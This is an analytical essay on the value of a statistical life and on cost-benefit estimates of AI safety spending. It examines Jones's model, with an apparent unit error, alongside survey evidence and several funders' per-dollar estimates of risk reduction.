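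Interviewers asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over ten years, and a vaccine or medicine that would cut this to 15. They could pay in instalments, and on average offered about $204 to protect a child under five and $169 to protect someone older. Dividing these amounts by the 5-in-1,000 cut in risk gives values of a statistical life (VSLs) of about $41,000 and $34,000.

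In another exercise, people chose between two programmes for their community. One might save six children and give $1,000 each to five families, while the other saved five children and gave $1,000 each to ten families. The interviewers then raised the number of cash transfers to see when people would switch to the programme that saved fewer children. About 38 percent never did, even when the cash reached $10 million, and their answers pull up the average. This exercise valued saving a young child at about $91,000 and an older person at $48,000. The central estimates in IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences*, $65,906 and $40,721, are midway between the results of the two methods.

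The value of a young child's life came out at 143 of GiveWell's units in the vaccine question and 318 in the choice between programmes. GiveWell settled on 100 for both children and adults, and later used a survey of about 70 of its donors to vary the weight by age. The weight now peaks at 134 for children aged five to nine. GiveWell calls the approach unsatisfactory and describes it as a series of ad hoc projects.

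The survey shows that many very poor people put saving lives far above extra income, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular ratio between the two. Only about 34 percent of respondents could say whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the larger risk, although the vaccine results exclude people who failed a basic test. In small pilots, making the vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay. If that pattern held generally, asking about the more effective vaccine would have produced a VSL one-fifteenth as high.

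GiveWell paid IDinsight $299,083 in 2025 to look for better ways to measure beneficiary preferences. GiveWell's staff saw only a 15 percent chance that a full new survey would change their ratio for young children, then 116 to 1, by more than half, according to *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*. In pilots in Kenya and India, researchers had people explain the questions back to them, gave them time to think, and tried techniques meant to reward honest answers. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that none of this made the answers more consistent. About a quarter of respondents still said that no number of cash transfers could outweigh one more child's life.

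IDinsight recommends keeping the 2019 willingness-to-pay questions and, in *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*, cites similar results in Kenya six years apart as a reason for more confidence in the method. Those results do suggest that the answers are stable. But refusing any trade between lives and money is different from naming a very high price, so the analyst still has to invent a price to average a refusal with the other answers.

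### Measuring wellbeing directly

Another approach uses people's reports about their lives instead of their preferences. One wellbeing-year, or WELLBY, is one extra point of life satisfaction, on a 0–10 scale, for one person for one year. The Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) uses trials of cash transfers in Kenya to estimate how much doubling someone's consumption raises their satisfaction and how quickly the effect fades. It then estimates the satisfaction lost when a child under five dies, including the family's grief.

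Averting a small child's death is worth 154 consumption doublings if death is bad because of all the satisfaction the child would have had. It is worth 33 if the loss counts for less because a small child has only a weak psychological connection to their future self. Both calculations use the same data, so more surveys of life satisfaction would not settle which view is right.

Valuing a year of life in WELLBYs also requires a neutral point, the score at which being alive is no better than not existing. For someone who scores 4, a year of life is worth four WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0 but two if it is 2. The neutral point does not affect the value of a rise from 4 to 5. It poses the same problem as ū, but is measured in points of satisfaction.

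Some funders combine the approaches. Founders Pledge's *Our approach to moral weights* converts income doublings into WELLBYs using the cash-transfer data. To value a life, it gives equal weight to the figures from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, the views of people in extreme poverty, and its own calculation of the happiness a saved life would contain.

### What people will pay and what saving a life costs

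The American value of a statistical life (VSL), $10 million, is the most that people would collectively pay to avert one expected death among themselves. It differs from the cost of averting a death, which can be far lower. GiveWell estimates that saving a life with vitamin A supplements costs between $1,000 and $8,500, depending on the location. A high VSL is compatible with a low cost, because the most people would pay for something can exceed what it costs.

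A commenter compared the two figures in response to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a post summarising Jones's 2025 paper ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). The commenter objected that charities recommended by GiveWell save lives for about $5,000 each, while the VSL Jones uses is 2,000 times higher, so the same money would save far more lives, and much more reliably, through global health programmes. The commenter still saw other arguments for AI safety, such as the value of future generations.

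Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was trying to persuade policymakers rather than choose the best cause. In this reading, Jones uses a standard government figure and counts only Americans over the next 20 years because policymakers routinely judge spending this way.

The reply is right that Jones asks what a country should spend, not where a donor should give. But even for a donor who would otherwise buy malaria nets, the factor of 2,000 doesn't show that nets save more lives per dollar. The $10 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL), not an estimate of what it costs to save a life through AI safety. If safety research averted expected deaths at $1,000 each, it would save more expected lives per dollar than nets, whatever the VSL.

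A government using a VSL of $10 million would break even if the $100 million safety budget averted ten expected American deaths. A donor who could otherwise save lives for $5,000 each would need it to avert 20,000 expected deaths, assuming both care only about the number of deaths.

### Do richer people's lives count for more?

People with more money pay more for safety, so the VSL rises with income. Its income elasticity is the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1 percent. Differentiating the formula for the VSL gives an elasticity of η + 1/v, where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. With Jones's v of 6, the elasticity is about 1.2 at η = 1 and 2.2 at η = 2.

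Estimates are scattered around these predictions. Hammitt reports that analyses pooling many wage studies mostly find income elasticities of the VSL between 0.5 and 1, which is too low even for log utility. But American wages from 1940 to 1980 imply 1.5 to 2, and surveys in Chengdu, China, in 2005 and 2016 imply 3. The studies that compare different years attribute the entire rise in the VSL to income, although attitudes to risk could also have changed.

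Small differences in elasticity matter when the income gap is a hundredfold. A commission chaired by the economist Lisa Robinson, whose advice Open Philanthropy reviewed, recommended trying several calculations. Starting from an American VSL of 160 times income, an elasticity of 1 gives $80,000 for someone earning $500 a year. An elasticity of 1.5 gives $8,000, but the commission set a minimum of 20 times income, so the value becomes $10,000.

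IDinsight's vaccine question implies a VSL of about $41,000 for a young child, among people who consume roughly $300 a year. That is about 1/245 of the American figure, but a dollar is also worth much more to these families. Under log utility, $41,000 represents as much welfare to them as $6.8 million would to people on $50,000, so most of the gap disappears. At η = 1.59, it would represent as much as about $140 million, which is 14 times the American VSL. It is hard to believe that dying is so much worse for the poor, so unless the survey answers are badly inflated, this comparison is evidence against using a high η across such a wide income gap.

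If deaths are valued by each country's willingness to pay, without converting dollars into welfare, averting a death in a rich country counts for far more than averting one in a poor country. Suppose the $100 million budget averted ten expected deaths in the United States and ten in Kenya. At $10 million and $41,000 each, the total benefit is $100.4 million, nearly all of it from the American deaths. Using the American figure for everyone gives $200 million. Using Coefficient Giving's value of about $CG 3.2 million for an adult, also the same everywhere, gives $CG 64 million. This total is lower because Coefficient Giving values a healthy year at two years' income, whereas a year of life is worth six years' consumption in Jones's figures.

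National figures make sense when the people protected also pay for the protection. If the Kenyan government taxed villagers to spend $10 million per life saved, it would take money they need for food and give them safety they value less. But this reasoning doesn't apply when an outside donor pays, because the villagers give up nothing.

There is also a philosophical argument for giving richer people's lives more weight. If income makes life better, and extending a better life does more good, then saving a rich person does more good than saving a poor one. Open Philanthropy called this reasoning "deeply concerning". It did not settle how to trade lives against income in rich countries, where it would test values from two to six years' income. It thought the question mattered little in practice, since saving lives in poor countries is so much cheaper. That reasoning is less useful for a global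 catastrophe, because the same safety spending protects both rich and poor people.

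## How much of its income should a country give up to reduce AI risk?

When a country pays for AI safety by consuming less, m_a is the wellbeing that its households lose, and the value of a statistical life (VSL) expresses a lower risk of death in the same terms. Jones combined the two in a 2025 model and found that, in the baseline case, the country should spend 15.8 percent of its income on safety every year for ten years. This figure appears to come from a mismatch of units, and correcting it reduces the baseline result to zero. A smaller case for spending remains, but it depends heavily on what the first few billion dollars achieve.

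### The condition for the best budget

The country in the model has one typical citizen, who divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x over a period of several years. At the end of the period AI may kill everyone, with a probability δ(x) that falls as x rises. The citizen cares only about their own life and chooses x to maximise:

**u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, with c + x = y**

V is the utility of the rest of the citizen's life, and β discounts it because it comes later. Another dollar of safety spending costs the citizen u′(c), the marginal utility of income. It also lowers the risk by −δ′(x), which is worth −δ′(x) × βV. At the best budget the cost and the gain are equal:

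**u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV**

Now multiply both sides by x and divide them by u′(c) × c. The left side becomes x/c. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, x/c is the same as s/(1 − s). The right side splits into three factors:

**s / (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life**

The risk is δ(x), where x is safety spending. The elasticity, −δ′(x)x/δ(x), is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life, βV/(u′(c)c), is the value of the citizen's remaining life in multiples of their consumption.

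Jones first uses deliberately low numbers. With an elasticity of 0.01, spending 1 percent more would lower a risk of 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. Jones sets the risk at 1 percent over the next two decades. A VSL of $10 million is about 180 times American consumption per person ($56,000 in 2023). Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP could be optimal.

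Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* restates the condition in dollars, which makes it easier to check. The best x is the elasticity times $100,000, the value of avoiding a 1 percent risk of death. With an elasticity of 0.01, x is $1,000 per person, but the 0.01 is a guess, which Lashkari marked with two question marks.

The $1,000 is the total for the whole period and equals 1.8 percent of one year's consumption. A country that spread it over ten years would spend 0.18 percent a year.

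### The full model and its results

The shortcut treats the elasticity as a fixed number, although it should change as spending grows. The full model therefore specifies how the risk responds to money:

**δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax)**

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it. The parameter a controls how quickly spending reduces this avoidable part. Jones sets it by asking what fraction of the avoidable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's income on safety.

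In the baseline, the risk before any spending (δ₀) is 1 percent, half of it is avoidable, and spending a year's GDP removes half of the avoidable part. That leaves a risk of 0.75 percent, the figure given in Jones's slides from August 2025. The baseline also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years and that η is 2. The value of a statistical life (VSL) falls from $10 million to $7.5 million because someone with 40 years left to live today will have only 30 left by then.

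With these inputs, the best budget is 15.8 percent of income a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The best budget falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is half as large, and rises to 29.5 percent if the citizen also values one future generation as large as the present one. The lowest budget that Jones tabulates is 5.9 percent, for the case where only a fifth of the risk is avoidable.

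Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied the effectiveness of spending and drew the initial risk from 0 to 2 percent, the avoidable share from 0 to 100 percent, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million and the length of the period from 5 to 20 years. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of income. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of runs and zero in 33.1 percent. When the initial risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8 percent.

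Zero is the best budget when even the first dollar costs more wellbeing than it protects. Jones gives an approximate test for this:

**ξ × T × WTP < 1**

Here ξ is the fraction of the avoidable risk that spending a year's income would remove, and T is the number of years in the period. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the value of removing all the avoidable risk, as a share of income. In the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the country should spend. It should spend nothing if money is a fifth as effective, or if the initial risk is 0.1 percent.

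### Checking the baseline in dollars

The baseline result fails a simple comparison of cost and benefit. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income per person, or $88,000 at American consumption levels. It lowers the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points. At $7.5 million a life, that reduction is worth about $25,000, less than half a year's consumption. Each person therefore pays more than three times what the added safety is worth, and the true gap is larger because each dollar given up hurts more than the last.

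Even if the 15.8 percent is read as a share of a single year's income, the cost exceeds the benefit. Spending about $8,800 would lower the risk by only 0.05 points, which is worth about $3,900.

The cause seems to be that the model uses 1 for two different amounts of income. In the footnote that sets the effectiveness of spending, 1 is income over the whole ten-year period, so one year's income is 0.1. In the footnote that sets the value of life, 1 is a single year's consumption, which makes a life worth 180. Measured against ten years' consumption, a life is worth 18, so the model's value of life is ten times too high relative to the money spent on protecting it.

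With consistent units, T drops out of the test for whether the best budget is zero. Removing all the avoidable risk is worth 60 percent of a year's income, but spending a full year's income removes only half of that risk, so the average dollar buys 30 cents' worth of safety. The first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth, which is still less than a dollar, so the best budget in the baseline is zero.

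The table shows the results of solving the model's equation again with spending and the value of life in the same unit. All cases use a ten-year period.

| Case | Jones's result, share of income a year | Value of the first dollar in consistent units | Best budget in consistent units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1 percent risk | 15.8% | $0.42 | 0 |
| 0.5 percent risk | 8.3% | $0.21 | 0 |
| 2 percent risk | 23.2% | $0.85 | 0 |
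| 20 percent of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% | $0.17 | 0 |
| 80 percent of the risk is avoidable | 20.8% | $0.68 | 0 |
| A year's income removes 80 percent of the avoidable risk | 12.5% | $0.98 | 0 |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% | $0.63 | 0 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | $1.55 | about 5% |
| 5 percent risk | not tabulated | $2.12 | 8.3% |
| 10 percent risk | not tabulated | $4.23 | 15.8% |

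The last two rows match figures at the top of the table because, over ten years, the mismatch has the same effect as multiplying the risk by ten. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade can therefore accept the 15.8 percent figure, given the model's other assumptions. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, but those answers were not specifically about the next ten years.

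A rough calculation with the same ranges suggests that the best budget would be zero in more than three-quarters of the simulation runs, rather than in a third.

Jones's draft from January 2025 contained both footnotes, and the slides from August 2025 repeat the results. The abstract of the published book chapter, Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), still supports spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, where Jones teaches, reported the 1 percent figure, the average of just over 8 percent and the third of scenarios with no spending. Neither Lashkari nor Judith Chevalier raises the question of units in their discussions of the work. The dollar comparison holds whatever the explanation for the mismatch.

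### What the first dollars achieve

The shortcut still supports some spending after the correction. For the United States, $1,000 per person comes to $340 billion, or $34 billion a year over ten years. That is about a third of the $100 billion a year that Jones calls straightforward to justify in his slides, but more than 30 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

The shortcut and the full model give different answers because they assume different returns on the first dollars. With a constant elasticity, a country that spends very little gets an enormous return on the next dollar, since even a small sum is a large percentage increase, so the best budget can never be zero. The full model instead starts from the effect of spending an entire year's national income and spreads that effect fairly evenly over the trillions of dollars.

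The $100 million budget from the worked example illustrates the difference. In the full model's baseline, it lowers the probability of extinction by about 2 in 100 million, which averts about six expected American deaths. These are worth $42 million after discounting, so the country loses $58 million. Suppose instead that the elasticity is 0.01 and the country would otherwise spend $10 billion on safety over the period. The $100 million is then a 1 percent increase, so it lowers a 1 percent risk of extinction by one in a million. That averts 340 expected deaths, worth $3.4 billion.

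The two answers differ by a factor of 80, although both start from the same risk and VSL. Neither curve is based on data about safety research. It seems more plausible that a small field has some unusually good projects to fund than that its first $100 million works about as well as its first trillion, but this doesn't establish an elasticity of 0.01 rather than 0.0001. At 0.0001, the budget would be worth $34 million, less than it costs.

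Lashkari raises the related difficulty that most proposals for reducing catastrophic risk would also affect how AI develops, so a country can't always choose its safety budget separately from its pace of development. If a safety measure delays useful products, people lose consumption from the delay as well as from the taxes they pay.

A cautious government also has no obvious way to treat these guessed probabilities. Lashkari suggests ambiguity aversion, which means choosing the policy that does best under the worst probabilities one considers plausible. A government that is pessimistic about AI would then spend more, but one that is pessimistic about research might consider it plausible that the money has no effect, and would then spend nothing.

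### A standard cost-benefit case

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley avoid choosing a curve by estimating the cost and effect of a particular package of vaccine research, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They project that the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe over that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people.

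The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points then saves 181,500 expected American lives out of 330 million people. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, about 1.6 times the cost.

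These are cautious inputs. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, and that alone raises the benefit-cost ratio above 5. Also using a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent raises it above 20. About 80 percent of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive, so the case doesn't depend on future generations. The case is weaker if the government places a lower dollar value on health. At $100,000 for each quality-adjusted life year, the cautious inputs give a benefit of $412 billion, barely more than the cost.

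They defend the 0.1 points with a thought experiment, asking the reader to imagine many worlds that match ours in everything we know and vary in everything we don't. The assumption holds if the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This clarifies the claim, but the number is still a judgement.

Only up to $10 billion of the package is for AI, and most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. The package could therefore pass the test even if its AI component achieved nothing. Shulman and Thornley say the pandemic measures would be worth funding just to prevent outbreaks about as damaging as Covid-19. We can still use their figures to calculate how much AI safety spending must reduce risk to break even. On the cautious assumptions, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by about 1.5 in 100,000. For the $100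 million budget, the threshold is about 1.5 in 10 million.

### What countries have paid in practice

Jones motivates the model with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, which suggests a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. In 2020, when early estimates put Covid mortality at 0.44 percent, Hall, Jones and Klenow calculated that society would be willing to give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

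Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that we have little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. The comparison also leaves out how many deaths the lost output prevented. If it prevented deaths equal to 0.3 percent of the population, Americans paid roughly $1.1 million per life at current incomes, far below the $10 million VSL. They may have been willing to pay more, but what they gave up during Covid only weakly supports spending up to the limit implied by the VSL.

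Lashkari points out that deaths and the costs of avoiding them were much better defined for Covid than they are for an AI catastrophe, and proposes climate change as another comparison. About 0.6 to 1.2 percent of US spending goes to climate mitigation and prevention.

Asteroids are a closer match, because a large one could kill everyone. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that American work on deflecting them cost at most $3 billion and halved the danger. Over ten years, the work lowered the chance of an impact deadly to the United States by about 12 in a million. That comes to about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's baseline.

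The low cost per life is informative about the government's willingness to pay only if the government could have bought more safety at the same price and chose not to. Chevalier assumes this by supposing that each further dollar works as well as the last. If the best projects were just cheap, the low cost per life reflects good value and is weak evidence of willingness to pay. Chevalier allows that returns may diminish, but thinks spending is probably still low relative to the value of a statistical life (VSL).

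In a 2023 survey, 60 percent of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority and only 9 percent thought NASA shouldn't do it, so public indifference doesn't seem to be the reason. The reason may be that people find very small probabilities hard to judge, and the probabilities for AI are harder still. Or people may not think extinction is as bad as the sum of all the individual deaths, which is how Jones values it in the model.

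Countries also have a reason to let others pay, because research that prevents an AI catastrophe protects every country, including those that didn't contribute. By contrast, a household that stayed home during the pandemic mostly protected itself. Asteroid defence also protects every country, but Europe spends about half as much per person on it as the United States, and most countries spend almost nothing. Cooperation on AI may be harder because AI is so profitable. Chevalier warns that if the United States accepted costly limits on its own AI development, other countries might respond by taking more risks.

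Sharing the cost among countries would make larger budgets worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is worth only $646 billion to Americans, so the United States should fund it jointly with other countries rather than alone.

### Adding concern for people abroad

Jones's model assumes that citizens are entirely selfish, but real countries give some of their income to save strangers. A later extension of the model therefore divides income among consumption, foreign aid that saves lives now, and AI safety. A country's spending on life-saving aid shows how much consumption it will give up to save a stranger. Since safety spending protects about 8 billion people, a country that gives such aid should, to be consistent, give some weight to all of them. In the extension, this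 raises the share of income to spend on AI safety from the shortcut's 1.8 percent to about 4 percent.

Like the 1.8 percent, the 4 percent is a share of one year's consumption, paid once. It comes to about $2,200 per American, compared with $1,000 for the 1.8 percent.

The size of the increase depends on the value of a stranger's life inferred from aid. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. To raise the best budget from 1.8 to 4 percent, the lives of the other 7.7 billion people would have to be worth more than that in total, or about $500,000 each. If a government declines to give another $5,000 that would save a life, it values that life at less than $5,000. Even at $5,000 each, everyone outside the United States would add only about 1 percent to the American budget.

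Aid budgets may understate how much people care, since voters may doubt that aid works. But the gap between $5,000 and $500,000 is large, so the doubling requires assuming that people care much more than aid budgets suggest. For someone who cares a great deal about strangers, the extension reduces to spending on whatever saves the most lives per dollar.

### The most that complete safety could be worth

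Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much higher numbers by asking a different question. They imagine a planner for all of humanity who expects AI to take over economic decisions and bring rapid growth, but with some chance of extinction. They calculate what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to have the growth without the risk of extinction.

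Under log utility (η = 1), their answer for an immediate, one-off risk p reduces to:

**share given up = 1 − e^(−p × (v + g/ρ))**

v is the value of a year of life, measured in years' consumption. g is the growth rate that AI brings, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. The term g/ρ is there because extinction would also destroy the coming boom. With growth of 30 percent, a discount rate of 3 percent and a 10 percent risk, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption.

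The planner would still give up at least 10 percent a year to remove much smaller dangers, namely a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent risk 50 years later. With growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner would give up 25 percent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety.

These percentages are the most that would be worth paying for complete safety, not recommended budgets. The calculation has no equivalent of Jones's elasticity, so it doesn't show how much safety a given sum would buy. A planner who would pay 25 percent to remove the risk should still spend nothing on research that doesn't work. The planner also has an infinite horizon, which includes later generations, whereas Jones's baseline covers only the rest of one citizen's life.

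The answer also depends on the value placed on life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption instead of matching it to an estimate of the value of a statistical life. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which would mean someone could survive on roughly a dollar a year. Under log utility, this makes a year of life worth almost 11 years' consumption, compared with the six that Jones used in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Using six lowers the planner's minimum payment to remove the two 1 percent risks from about 12 percent of consumption to between 7 and 8 percent, which is still large.

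The same choice has extreme effects at higher values of η. At η = 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, it makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption. They find that the planner would refuse to develop transformative AI if the immediate risk of extinction were above 0.28 percent, even in exchange for growth of 30 percent a year. At η = 2, the limit is about 0.001 percent.

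Jones's slides summarise a similar calculation from *The A.I. Dilemma*, where the utility function does match a VSL and AI raises growth to 10 percent. People would accept a one-off risk of death of 33 percent under log utility, and of 2 percent or less when η is 2 or 3. If AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, they would accept about 25 percent even at η = 3, because each person would be trading one risk of death for another.

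## How much good does a safety budget do per dollar?

Growiec and Prettner calculated the value of complete safety, but a real funder buys a small reduction in risk. To compare that reduction with other uses of the money, the funder can convert its value into $CG, a unit equal to the value of $1 to someone earning $50,000. The conversion is simple, but it is hard to decide how much risk the money removes, and published assumptions about that differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

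### Converting a fall in risk into a multiple

Suppose the $100 million budget lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If each person would otherwise have lived another 40 years, that is 320,000 years of life. At Coefficient Giving's value of $CG 100,000 for a healthy year, the benefit is $CG 32 billion. Dividing by the $100 million cost gives a multiple of 320x.

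**multiple = fall in risk × people × years each × value of a year ÷ budget**

The three middle terms multiply to $CG 32 quadrillion, the loss if everyone alive today died. A $100 million budget reaches 1x when its benefit is $CG 100 million, or 1,000 years of life. That is 25 lives out of 8 billion, so the budget must lower the risk of everyone dying by about 3.1 in a billion for each 1x. A budget ten times as large would need ten times the reduction for the same multiple.

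The break-even risk reduction is this figure times the alternative's multiple, which is how much good the alternative does per dollar compared with giving the money to people on $50,000 a year. If the $100 million would otherwise have gone to those people, the safety work breaks even at 3.1 in a billion. Small cash gifts to people on $500 a year do 100 times as much good under log utility, ignoring delivery costs, which raises the threshold to 3.1 in 10 million. A charity that averts a young child's death for $5,000 does about 1,000 times as much good, which raises it to 3.1 in a million. A safety budget that lowers the risk by one in a million therefore does about three times as much good as the cash gifts and a third as much as the children's charity.

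The 40 years is a rough average. *Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research*, an online post from April 2026, uses 42.7 years and rounds down to 40 for its most cautious case. The date of the catastrophe matters more. If it happened in ten years, people alive today would lose about 30 years each instead of 40, and the multiple would fall from 320x to 240x. If it happened in 30 years, they would lose only ten, and the multiple would be 80x. These figures exclude people who haven't been born yet.

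### Three assumptions about effectiveness

In the baseline of Jones's model, which starts from a 1 percent risk, the first dollars do the most good. With American GDP at about $29 trillion, the first $100 million lowers the risk by about 1.2 in 100 million, which gives a multiple of nearly 4x. (The model treats GDP and consumption as the same thing. Using consumption, about $19 trillion, gives the 2 in 100 million mentioned earlier and a multiple of about 6x.)

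If we count the lives of all 8 billion people, this budget does several times as much good as giving the money to people living on $50,000 a year. The earlier calculation counted only Americans, and the budget cost them more than it was worth to them. Both calculations use Jones's assumption about how effective the research is, which no data support.

A second figure comes from Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, who estimated in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that reducing existential risk costs $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of risk. At that price, $100 million lowers the risk by 5 in 10 million and achieves 160x. Nuño Sempere discusses Cotra's estimate in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a report for the charity evaluator SoGive.

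The $20 billion figure is a poor guide to AI safety research, because Cotra was talking about ways to respond faster to new pathogens. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether it could spend a very large sum on reducing catastrophic risks without the returns becoming negligible. Cotra considered the figure conservative and thought work on AI was more cost-effective at the time.

The third assumption is that each doubling of the total effort so far lowers the risk by a fixed percentage. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (Hazem 2026) uses 5 percent. If the world has spent $5 billion on AI safety to date, another $100 million raises the total by 2 percent, which is about 0.029 of a doubling. At 5 percent per doubling, that lowers the risk by 0.14 percent in relative terms. A 1 percent risk then falls by 1.4 in 100,000, and the multiple is about 4,600x.

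Hazem took the 5 percent from an online comment that suggested a range of 5 to 10 percent, and says that nobody has measured it. The assumption implies diminishing returns, since going from $5 billion to $10 billion achieves about as much as going from $2.5 billion to $5 billion, at twice the cost. It can't hold down to zero spending, because going from zero to the first dollar would take infinitely many doublings.

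The $5 billion is also uncertain. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page, puts worldwide spending in 2025 at $0.7 billion to $1.25 billion, more than half of it inside AI companies, and growth at 35 to 50 percent a year. Extending that growth backwards, and forwards by one year, gives a total of roughly $3 billion to $6.5 billion by the end of 2026. This is weak evidence because companies rarely publish their safety spending, and *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of funders, could not determine how much Coefficient Giving had given in grants it doesn't make public. The multiple rises to about 7,600x if the true total is $3 billion and falls to about 2,300x if it is $10 billion.

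Jones and Hazem give answers more than a thousand times apart, even when both start from a 1 percent risk. The initial risk matters less. Hazem cites a 2023 report on a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while specialists put it at 3 percent. With 5 percent per doubling, those risks give multiples of about 1,700x and 14,000x. Agreement between the two groups would narrow the range by a factor of about eight, but it would not settle what research achieves.

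### What 0.01 percentage points of risk costs

Researchers often express effectiveness as the cost of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, a reduction of that size is worth $CG 3.2 trillion. Dividing this value by the cost gives the multiple, so a cost of $3.2 billion corresponds to 1,000x.

People who put a price on a basis point of risk reduction may mean what the reduction is worth, the price at which it would be as cost-effective as global health charities, or the lowest price available. Sempere thinks confusing these has made many projects look more valuable than they are.

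For example, one of the prices that Sempere collected is $3.5 billion. It comes from multiplying 7 billion people by $5,000, the approximate cost of saving a life through a global health charity, and taking 0.01 percent of the result. This is the most that a donor should pay if the only aim is to save people alive today, but it doesn't show whether anyone can buy the reduction at that price. Another forum user's range of $100 million to $1 billion is an estimate of what grants achieve, but it is based on a gut feeling about the projects seeking money.

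Sempere also based an estimate on the record of the AI safety community. He guessed that the community had lowered existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percent. He also guessed that it consisted of 300 to 10,000 people who had worked for three to seven years, at a cost of $70,000 to $150,000 a year each. These guesses imply a cost of between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction. The median is about $27 million, which corresponds to 120,000x.

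Some evidence supports the headcount and salary figures, but none supports the guess about how much risk the community has removed. Sempere reasoned only that the reduction was more than insignificant and definitely below 5 percent. SoGive's editor suspected that the reduction could be larger and the field smaller, which would make safety work look even better. The calculation also gives the average return on past work, and the next $100 million may achieve less if the best people and ideas already have funding.

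The expected benefit depends on the average risk removed per dollar, and with a range this wide, the average cost per basis point is a poor guide to it. Suppose removing a basis point of risk is equally likely to cost $10 million or $10 billion. The average cost is about $5 billion, which suggests that $100 million buys a fiftieth of a basis point. But $100 million would buy ten basis points in the first case and a hundredth of one in the second, for an average of about five. In Sempere's simulation, the average cost per basis point is $94 billion, which would imply a multiple of 34x, but the average risk removed per dollar implies about 435,000x. Almost all of the higher figure comes from the most optimistic combinations of guesses.

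Sempere proposes two limits for funders. He would enthusiastically support a project that removes a basis point of existential risk for $5.4 million or less, because at that price the existing funders could eliminate all existential risk with the money they have. He would reject a project that costs more than about $3 billion per basis point, his median estimate for a scenario in which tens of millions of people work for decades to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from 100% to zero. That upper limit happens to correspond to about 1,000x, so a project that exceeds it would also do less for people alive today than the children's charity.

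The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built a model for comparing work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Its default settings include an AI safety "megaproject" costing at least $8 billion. In the online discussion of *Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, a commenter said that the project had a 3 percent chance of success and that the overall reduction in existential risk was about 0.6 percent, for $8 billion to $20 billion. If the 0.6 percent means percentage points, reducing the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) costs about $130 million to $330 million. Sempere's report gives $1.6 million to $4 million for the same project, which seems to be an arithmetic error.

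One objection in the discussion was that $8 billion ought to buy more than a 3 percent chance of success. A Rethink Priorities staff member replied that if alignment is too hard, no amount of money will solve it, and if it is easy, somebody will solve it without the extra money. Even if the difficulty is somewhere in between, getting companies and governments to adopt the solution may be very hard. This is a good argument that the chance of making a difference is well below 100 percent, but it is consistent with both 3 percent and 30 percent. The staff also told readers to put "very little trust" in the defaults because the team couldn't agree on them.

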